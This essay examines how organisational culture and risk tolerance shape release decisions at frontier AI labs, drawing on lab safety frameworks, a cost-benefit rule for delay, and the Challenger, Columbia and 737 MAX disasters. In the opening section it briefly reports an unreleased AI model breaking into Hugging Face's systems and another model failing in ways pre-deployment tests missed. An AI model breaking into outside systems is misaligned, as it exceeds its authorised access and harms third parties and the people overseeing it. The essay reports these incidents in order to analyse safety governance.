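# Organisational culture and risk tolerance in frontier AI labs

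## What are culture and risk tolerance, and where do they enter a release decision?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. Each makes several release decisions a year, choosing whether to make a model available to the public, to selected customers, or to its own staff and systems. The people who decide usually know a good deal about how the model performs on tests, but much less about what could go wrong once it is in use.

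Organisational culture is the set of beliefs and habits that members of an organisation share and seldom examine. Investigators of disasters in spaceflight, nuclear power and oil production have repeatedly traced bad decisions to it. Frontier AI labs now warn that their own products could cause deaths on a large scale, so their culture deserves the same scrutiny. Few researchers have studied it directly. Most of what outsiders know comes from company policies, accounts by current and former staff, and comparison with older industries. The policies are a good place to start because they set out who should decide and on what grounds, though they don't show whether staff follow the procedure in launch week.

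### The path of a release decision

Most of the large labs have a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Capability thresholds, the timing of tests and conditions for halting a deployment each appear in nine frameworks, and conditions for halting development appear in eight. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. This is a gap because a test that misses some of those abilities can make a model look safer than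 it is. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the path to a release decision in detail. It applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, and to powerful agents that only its own staff will use.

1. Staff run automated tests for three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. The results go into a Capabilities Report.
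2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. "High" means that the model significantly widens an existing route to severe harm. "Critical" means that it opens a new route with no ready precedent. The group can also ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attacks by outside experts.
3. For a model over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could come about, what stands in its way, how well those defences work and what risk remains. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or different conditions.
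4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Most of the power lies at the fourth step. The company's leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board provides the formal check. OpenAI (2025) described the board's committee as having authority to delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, the attorneys general of California and Delaware also secured a requirement that OpenAI's directors consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions.

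Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes its reasoning on whether the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks in Risk Reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is independent of the shareholders and chooses part of the board, provides part of the outside check. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request external review of the reports and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, both the board and the Trust must approve a report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what rivals' models already pose.

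These arrangements change quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. The same month OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary. In November it published separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

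### Culture, climate and tolerance

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist, divided culture into three levels: visible practices, professed values and unspoken assumptions. Visible practices are what a visitor would notice, such as meetings, forms and who attends a launch review. At OpenAI, they include sessions of the Safety Advisory Group. Professed values are what the organisation says it cares about, such as OpenAI's statement "We build for safety at every step". Unspoken assumptions are what members take for granted and rarely state. At a lab, these might include the belief that somebody will build the technology anyway, or that engineers can always patch a fault after release. Schein thought that these assumptions ultimately drive behaviour. They are also the hardest level for an outsider to see.

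Safety culture is narrower than organisational culture. It consists of the shared beliefs and habits that determine how an organisation treats danger in daily work. The term comes from the nuclear industry, where an international advisory group introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. Safety climate is what employees say, usually in a survey, about the priority their organisation gives to safety. Climate is easier to measure than culture and quicker to change. However, an organisation with bad underlying assumptions may still score well, and employees may give the answers they think their managers want to hear.

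Risk tolerance is the level of risk an organisation will accept. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want developers to express it as probability times severity per unit of time, or at least as a probability attached to a scenario. One of their examples is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had set its tolerance explicitly. Developers set it implicitly through the safeguards they choose, so most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

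Stated risk tolerance is the level of risk an organisation says in its policies that it will accept. Revealed risk tolerance is the level it accepts in practice, inferred from its decisions. OpenAI's stated tolerance, in its Preparedness Framework, is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an advisory group that recommends whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". Neither document gives a probability. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the passages on safeguards generally omit any level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right, although a number would not bind OpenAI much either if nobody could check it.

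Revealed risk tolerance is hard to infer from a release, because outsiders can't tell whether the lab judged the risk to be tiny or judged it to be large and released the model anyway.

### A rule for when to delay

Suppose a lab can release a model now, or spend some months on further tests and safeguards first. Let p₀ be the probability of a serious accident if it releases now, p₁ the probability if it waits, L the loss from an accident and C the cost of the delay. Releasing now costs p₀ × L on average. Waiting costs p₁ × L + C. Waiting is therefore the cheaper choice when

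(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

In words, delay is worthwhile when the fall in the probability of an accident, times the loss, exceeds the cost of delay.

Suppose, for illustration, that delay costs $100 million and an accident costs $100 billion. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.001, so delay is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of an accident by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the extra months reduce that probability from 0.5% to 0.3%, they save an expected $200 million and the lab should wait. If they reduce it only to 0.45%, they save an expected $50 million, and under this rule the lab should release.

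The formula counts only how much the risk would fall, not how high it is. If a model carries a 5% chance of disaster and no amount of testing would lower it, the rule gives no reason to wait. The lab should then separately decide whether to release the model at all, by comparing the whole expected loss with the benefits of release. The rule also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100 billion as equal to the certain loss of $100 million, and few people would accept that equivalence if the loss were mass death. It also adds up losses without regard to who bears them.

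### Where culture enters

Small changes in the inputs reverse the answer. The table starts from the case above in which delay cuts the probability by 0.2 percentage points, then changes one input at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Fall in probability (percentage points) | Loss | Cost of delay | Net value of delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | $100bn | $100m | +$100m | Delay |
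| Staff believe the safeguards already work | 0.05 | $100bn | $100m | −$50m | Release |
| The lab counts fewer kinds of harm | 0.2 | $10bn | $100m | −$80m | Release |
| Executives add the loss of a lead over a rival | 0.2 | $100bn | $300m | −$100m | Release |
| Nobody can settle the estimate | 0 to 0.4 | $100bn | $100m | −$100m to +$300m | Turns on the burden of proof |

Tests don't directly give the probability of harm. OpenAI's framework calls for "holistic judgment" on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Tests can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)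 describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company paused access after the model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. Because estimating the probability of harm takes so much judgement, a team that has seen twenty launches go well will probably start with a lower estimate than a team that has just had a scare.

The size of the loss depends on which harms count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The financial threshold in the *Preparedness Framework* is therefore at least a hundred times higher. OpenAI defends the higher bar as a way to give the worst risks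 proportionate attention, and says that its other safety work covers lesser harms. In 2025 the company removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, but the governance framework includes harmful manipulation. Other labs' frameworks also differ in the harms they cover. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's covers manipulation and misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend), while Meta's covers only cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons.

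A lab can measure some of what it loses by delaying a release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The rest of the loss depends on a forecast about rivals. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. On that view, delay harms the whole world, possibly a great deal. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen, and nobody outside a lab can audit such a forecast, so a lab could easily exaggerate the harm.

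Waiting also does less to lower the world's risk if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model. OpenAI's framework allows weaker safeguards in that case, but only if the company rigorously confirms the rival's release, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival.

The remaining factor is the burden of proof, a written or unwritten rule about whether safety or danger must be shown before work proceeds. In the last row of the table, a lab will release if its critics must prove danger and wait if its developers must prove safety, even though the evidence is the same. OpenAI's documents place the burden differently at different steps. When testing capability, the company has treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they were, because it could not rule that out. For Critical capabilities,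 its framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But at the last step, executives can proceed even if the advisory group is not confident that the safeguards are sufficient.

Anthropic recommends that the whole industry require a "strong argument" for safety, but says it "cannot commit to following" this recommendation alone. In August 2026 OpenAI temporarily made going ahead depend on evidence of safety. Constellation Research, in *OpenAI*, quoted the company as holding back its largest planned training run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". By December OpenAI wanted a common rule requiring developers to show adequate safeguards at each successive threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the proposal left open the exact threshold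 for the first check and how a lab would pass it.

### Deciding without an accident record

An aviation regulator can compare its target with data from millions of hours of flight. The labs have no catastrophes to count, and a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of an accident per release is p, the chance of n releases in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 0.1%, a lab would need about 3,000 releases without an accident. After 30 such releases, it could rule out only probabilities above about 9.5% with the same confidence. Even this assumes that the releases are alike, but a new frontier model is meant to do things that the last one could not. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that experience from past deployments is useful, but that new kinds of risk may call for strong safeguards against harms that have never happened.

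The usual substitute is a risk model. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation break the path to an accident into steps and estimate each one. Campos and colleagues propose doing the same for AI, using expert surveys to get the numbers. For instance, they suggest asking which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. This is better than a hunch because other people can dispute each step. But the people who know an unreleased model best usually work for the lab that built it, so the lab's culture affects these estimates too.

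The rule is still of some use if a lab uses it to work out how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of an accident to be worthwhile. With the invented figures, a three-month delay would have to reduce it by 0.1 percentage points, and nobody needs to know whether the risk is 0.5% or 5%. The people at the meeting can then discuss whether three more months of work could plausibly achieve that reduction, and what each of them would accept as evidence that it could not.

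## How did aerospace organisations come to accept risks they had meant to avoid?

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. A joint in the right-hand booster rocket had leaked. Engineers had known for more than eight years that the joint was weak, and several of them had argued against the launch the evening before. A presidential commission took sworn testimony from nearly everyone involved and published many of the internal memos, so outsiders can follow the decision almost hour by hour. Nobody has comparable records from an AI lab. Challenger can only be an analogy for the decision to release an AI model, but the people who approved the launch were in a similar position to those who approve a release, with test data they only partly understood, a clean record and a schedule to meet.

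### How damage became acceptable

Each booster came in steel segments, joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings sealed each of these "field joints", the second as a backup to the first. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), or Rogers Commission, traced the problem with the shuttle's booster joints back to a test in 1977. Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, pressurised a booster case with water and found that the joint opened when it should have closed. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would matter in flight. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He wrote two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed, and the Commission found no reply to either.

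On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded an O-ring in a booster field joint to a depth of 0.053 inches. No field joint on any recovered booster ever showed deeper erosion, yet managers did not mention the erosion at the readiness review for the next flight.

NASA had classed the joint as "1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup, the second ring. Marshall removed the R in December 1982, after tests persuaded its managers that the second ring might not seal once the joint had flexed. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol continued to believe that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases, and some of their documents still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards.

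By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times. O-rings showed erosion, soot or heat damage after 14 of those flights, counting the joints at the rocket nozzles. On seven flights the damage was in the field joints, the type that failed on Challenger.

| Flight | Date | Joint temperature | Field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | November 1981 | 70°F | Erosion, the deepest on record |
| 41-B | February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion |
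| 41-C | April 1984 | 63°F | Heat on the first ring |
| 41-D | August 1984 | 70°F | Erosion |
| 51-C | January 1985 | 53°F | Erosion and soot past the first ring in two joints; heat on one second ring |
| 61-A | October 1985 | 75°F | Soot past the first ring in two joints |
| 61-C | January 1986 | 58°F | Erosion |
| Challenger (51-L) | January 1986 | 31°F | Joint failed |

After flight 41-B, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. Managers accepted erosion on future flights because of this margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and never sealed. The second ring held, though gas had eroded it too.

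Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint over the O-ring problem, a formal hold on flights until somebody resolves a problem or explains why it will not recur. He then waived it for six consecutive flights. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, though the company had not found a solution. The chairman of the commission investigating the Challenger accident later asked Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, why he had drafted the request. "Because I was asked to do it," he said. Five days before Challenger's launch, somebody marked the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that the entry was a mistake.

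One of the safeguards probably increased the damage to the joints. Before each flight, technicians blew air into the joint to check that the rings sealed, but the air left holes in the protective putty through which hot gas could later reach the rings. Marshall raised the air pressure to make the check more reliable. The share of flights with nozzle joint damage rose from 12% to 56% after the first increase and to 88% after the second. NASA and Thiokol both knew about the holes, but they accepted them because they wanted a check they could trust.

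### The night before the launch

The forecast for 28 January was about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest joints on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), a year before, and soot had got past the first ring in two places on that flight. Thiokol had since tested how quickly the rubber springs back after being squeezed. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In flight the rings had to seal within a fraction of a second.

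Thiokol raised its concerns in a first call with NASA at 5.45 p.m. and suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon of the next day to launch. Marshall's deputy shuttle manager took this as a recommendation to delay. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had raised only "some questions and issues".

A larger teleconference began at 8.45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, said that pressing cold rubber into the gap was like shoving in a brick where a sponge was needed. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Someone on the call pointed out that there had also been soot after a launch at 75°F. When Boisjoly was asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's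 advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might not fly until April under that rule.

Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, with sketches and photographs, until they realised no one was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launch.

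When the Commission asked Lund why he had changed his mind, he said that Marshall had for years made Thiokol defend its claim to be ready. That evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. Boisjoly described the same reversal, but Hardy remembered an ordinary technical discussion with hard questions on all sides, and Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. Lund's account is stronger evidence than Boisjoly's, because Lund was admitting his own error. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that Thiokol could not have proved the joints would fail, because five of them held even on the flight that killed the crew.

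Better evidence was available to the managers, who compared temperatures only across flights with damage. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. According to the Commission, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven with damaged field joints would have been about 1 in 250. But the pattern is weaker than the Commission suggested, because its count matches the field joints alone. When the nozzle joints are included, ten of the nineteen warmer flights whose boosters were recovered also had damage, and the chance rises to about 1 in 9.

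Edward Tufte, a statistician, has argued that the full data would probably have changed the decision to launch Challenger. Aerossurance, an aviation consultancy, reports his view in *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* but doubts that anyone had collected the data in one place by the time of the decision. Even a perfect chart would have left a 22-degree temperature gap between the coldest previous flight and the Challenger launch.

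The argument also made delay seem more disruptive. Thiokol's first suggestion would have delayed the launch by a few hours. By late evening Mulloy was considering a permanent limit of 53°F, which could have grounded the shuttle for much of every winter. His objection to the rule was fair, but NASA could have waited a day to launch and argued about the rule afterwards.

### One in 100, or one in 100,000

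In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Engineers disagreed about the risk of failure. For the shuttle's main engines alone, those at Marshall estimated it at 1 in 300, while those at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, estimated it at 1 in 10,000. NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman put more trust in the record of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was a fair estimate for a mature design, and that great care might bring the risk slightly below 1 in 100.

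Twenty-four safe flights were weak evidence for choosing between the two estimates. If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was almost 100%. The clean record therefore favoured the managers' figure by a factor of less than 1.3, which is very little when the two estimates are a thousand times apart. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft engineer on the OECD's AI site, points out that the shuttle programme lost two of its 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5. The probability of two or more losses in 135 flights was about 39% at the engineers' figure and about one in a million at the managers'.

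Feynman also objected to how officials described safety margins. On an earlier flight, gas had burned into a ring to a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. He compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

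### Vaughan's explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that the rules had allowed the danger to grow. She says she began her research expecting to find, roughly, that managers knew the joint was dangerous and gambled to protect the schedule.

She calls this process the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known anomaly as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster. When damage appeared, engineers studied it, found that the joint had still worked, widened the range of damage they considered acceptable, and judged the next case against that wider range. The readiness reviews fit this description well. Reviewers repeatedly passed erosion because it was within the "data base" of earlier flights.

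Production pressure, the push to keep working or launching despite doubts, explains why the range nearly always widened. NASA had promised Congress and its customers cheap, routine flights. According to the Commission, it planned 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine in 1985 had already strained the programme. Vaughan thought this pressure worked mainly through habit, as people at NASA came to treat flying as the default and anyone who wanted to stop had to justify stopping. The Commission also thought the safety programme had weakened since the Moon landings. The Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted its finding that the thorough checks of that period had become "ineffective".

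The third part of Vaughan's theory is structural secrecy, the idea that people in a large organisation can be kept ignorant even if nobody is hiding anything. Information about the joint passed through several levels of review, and staff shortened it at each one. In February 1985 Marshall's shuttle office saw an 18-page briefing that warned about cold, but headquarters received a single page that didn't mention temperature. On the night of the teleconference, Marshall's managers classed the dispute as a matter for their own level and considered it resolved. The four top officials in the launch decision, including the launch director, testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objection.

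If managers knowingly broke the rules, NASA could try to prevent a repeat by replacing them and punishing future offenders. But if Vaughan is right, their replacements would probably have done the same, because each step looked reasonable to the people taking it.

The Commission was harsher than Vaughan. It criticised Marshall's tendency to keep serious problems to itself, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to please a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission's view was that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. At least one rule was also broken. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the next level up, but the O-ring constraint never reached that level.

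Vaughan's theory explains the years of drift better than the evening before the launch. By then engineers had named the hazard, explained how it worked and given a temperature below which they opposed launching. Vaughan argues that NASA's engineering culture demanded numbers and Boisjoly had none, so his case was weak by his listeners' standards. But Mulloy's evidence also had gaps. He relied partly on two tests at 30°F that used a full-size ring in a laboratory fixture, not a real booster joint. Neither side could show what would happen at 31°F, but this counted only against the engineers.

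### A teacher on board

Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, was on Challenger as the first participant in NASA's Teacher in Space programme. Schools across the United States showed the launch live. Her presence implied that the shuttle had become safe enough for ordinary people. Feynman thought this was one of the worst effects of NASA's exaggerated claims. In a passage quoted in Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, he complained that NASA had encouraged citizens to fly in a dangerous machine as if it were an airliner. He wrote that astronauts, like test pilots, should at least know their risks.

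The Commission concluded that NASA had decided to launch without outside intervention. After the accident, journalists had speculated that the White House wanted the shuttle in orbit for the president's State of the Union address, due on the evening of the launch. The officials who made the decision swore to the Commission that nobody outside had pressed them. They had strong reasons to deny such pressure, so their testimony does not prove much. Still, the schedule and the contract explain the decision well enough without White House pressure, and the objections that Mulloy and Hardy recalled making were about data and launch rules.

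A symbolic gesture can also affect a decision without anyone giving an order. An agency that publicly put the risk at 1 in 100 could hardly have invited a teacher to fly, so inviting her made the honest estimate more embarrassing to state. This is an inference from the circumstances, and none of the testimony confirms it.

### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint, and the shuttle flew 87 more missions without a loss. Then on 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing.

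The loss of Columbia closely resembled that of Challenger. Under the design rules, nothing was supposed to fall off the tank and hit the shuttle, yet foam had been doing so since the first flight. Technicians repaired the damage each time, and managers came to regard it as a maintenance job. When engineers saw film of foam hitting Columbia, they asked for images of the wing in orbit, but managers turned them down. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, as they had before Challenger. It also described a new source of schedule pressure, a February 2004 deadline for a section of the space station. NASA had given managers a screensaver that counted down to it.

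*NASA Cultures*, part of a volume on the agency's history, quotes the Board as tracing the Columbia accident to the shuttle programme's "history and culture". Vaughan had given evidence to the Board and helped to write the relevant part of its report. Her theory may well be correct, but Columbia does not independently confirm it, because some of the people looking for the pattern already expected to find it.

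The loss of Columbia shows that fixing the O-rings was not enough. Thousands of NASA staff had read about the O-rings, but the foam was a different part, and other managers handled it. The run of 87 safe flights probably made it easier to relax, but a run that long had a 27% chance of happening even at the shuttle's eventual loss rate of 1 in 67.5. NASA reorganised its safety oversight after this second accident.

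### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike NASA with the shuttle, Boeing had a direct competitor for its best-selling aircraft. In 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of the A320, and Boeing responded with the 737 MAX, a new version of a design from the 1960s. Two 737 MAXs crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Larger engines had changed the way the Boeing 737 MAX handled, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilot. The final design relied on a single sensor at a time. In both fatal crashes, that sensor gave a false reading and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

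Commercial promises gave Boeing a financial reason not to question that assumption. Boeing had told airlines that pilots of the older 737 would not need simulator training for the new one, and it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did. Describing MCAS as a major new system would have put the promise at risk, and MCAS did not appear in the pilots' manual. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted on the regulator's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

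The Boeing case fits Vaughan's theory less well than the shuttle accidents do. MCAS was new, so Boeing had no long series of warnings to get used to before the first crash. There was also evidence of deception. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the regulator about the software. A jury later acquitted the only pilot who stood trial.

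The months between the two 737 MAX crashes more closely resemble Challenger. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. When grounding the aircraft meant taking hundreds of them away from airlines, the agency tolerated far more risk than its one-in-a-billion design standard allowed.

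### Experiments on near misses

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested experimentally whether near misses make people bolder, which case histories cannot show because too many other factors are involved. They defined a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure.

In one experiment, students and NASA staff read about a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft who had skipped some checks under time pressure. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the outcome varied. In one version the mission went well, in another a fault appeared and the craft survived only because of where the sun happened to be, and in the third the same fault destroyed the mission. Participants rated the manager much the same after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure, even though the near miss and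 the failure differed only in luck.

In a second experiment, each participant ran a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to keep driving when a storm threatened. Everyone saw the same data on how often the rover would fail. According to the online companion to Dillon and Tinsley's paper, one group also read a paragraph with near-miss information. People in that group were more willing to drive on. Dillon and Tinsley argue that a near miss lowers the risk people feel, even when the risk they calculate stays the same.

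A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they see it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risk after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The engineers and managers at Thiokol had divided in this way over the flight of January 1985. Boisjoly took the soot behind the first ring as a sign that the seal had nearly failed, while his managers noted that it had held.

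The experiments isolate the effect of luck, which no accident inquiry can do, but the participants were judging a story or playing a game, with no crew to protect and no colleague who disagreed. Real operators also don't know the true odds, so each safe flight should reassure them a little, but they take more reassurance from it than they should. In a later article, Tinsley says that poor leadership sometimes explains why an organisation fails to learn from near misses, but that more basic psychological factors also play a part. Those factors would help to explain why competent engineers at NASA made the same mistake twice.

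### What disasters leave out

The managers at the teleconference looked only at flights with damage, so they missed the effect of cold. Studying only disasters is a similar mistake. Investigators can nearly always find a warning that somebody ignored, but to judge how well such warnings predict disaster, they would have to know how often other organisations ignored similar ones and nothing happened.

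Suppose that one project in a hundred ends in disaster, and that 90% of the disasters follow a warning that managers had long tolerated. If managers also tolerated such a warning in 80% of the safe projects, finding one raises the estimated chance of disaster only from 1% to about 1.1%. If they did so in only 20%, the estimate rises to about 4.3%. These figures are invented. How strongly a tolerated warning predicts disaster depends on the real ones, which nobody has.

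Feynman examined the shuttle's liquid-fuelled main engines to see whether the trouble went beyond the boosters, and found much the same decline in standards. Turbine blades kept cracking. The original rule had required two sample engines to run for twice the time that NASA wanted to certify. NASA gradually relaxed this rule until it was certifying blades for 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had already found a crack. It also began to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, not a cracked one. By Vaughan's standards this was a clear case of normalised deviance. Yet the engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, and in 135 missions they never caused the loss of a shuttle.

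Part of the reason the blades did not cause a disaster may be that engineers kept working on them, and a new shape and coating seemed to stop the cracks. Luck may also have helped. Relaxed standards led to disaster in one part of the shuttle but not in another, and someone reading the 1985 paperwork could not have told which part would fail. Tolerating an anomaly is still a bad sign, since it means that the operators do not fully understand their machine, but it is a poor predictor of when the machine will fail.

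Hindsight also affects how people read the record. In October 1985 Ebeling, a manager on the booster programme, began a report with the word "HELP!" He was complaining about slow paperwork and a shortage of staff on the team meant to fix the seals. Managers in any large project get notes like that, but this one now reads like a prophecy. A fair test would need a list of such complaints drawn up before anyone knew the outcome. An AI lab would have to log every anomaly that staff noticed and let pass, including the warnings before the Hugging Face breach and all the others that came to nothing.

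## Does a strong safety culture prevent accidents, and would it do so in AI?

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed bound to have disasters but had not had them, whereas accident inquiries start with organisations that failed. They chose the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California. They came to call these high-reliability organisations, meaning those that run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Under one early definition, such an organisation could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not.

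Their work is the main source of the idea that a lab could make itself safe through its culture. These organisations have an impressive safety record, but the evidence that culture produced it is much weaker, and AI labs work under very different conditions.

### What the Berkeley researchers saw

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on two aircraft carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise. One officer compared the work to running San Francisco Airport with a crew of 20-year-olds and a single short runway, wet with salt water and oil, that rocks from side to side.

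A jet landing on a carrier hooks one of four cables stretched across the deck, each attached to a machine that absorbs the pull. The jet may catch any of the cables, so the crew must set all four machines for its weight. A setting that is too heavy can tear the hook off the jet, and one that is too light can let the jet roll off the end of the deck. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen as others call out and repeat the settings. By April 1987 the Enterprise had handled 250,000 landings, which took about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting.

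Veterans thought that six or seven serious errors of this kind had happened across the fleet in twenty years. Rochlin and colleagues put the rate at about one in a million settings. That figure depends on people's memories, and the Navy did not record an important kind of near miss, in which somebody corrected a wrong setting in time.

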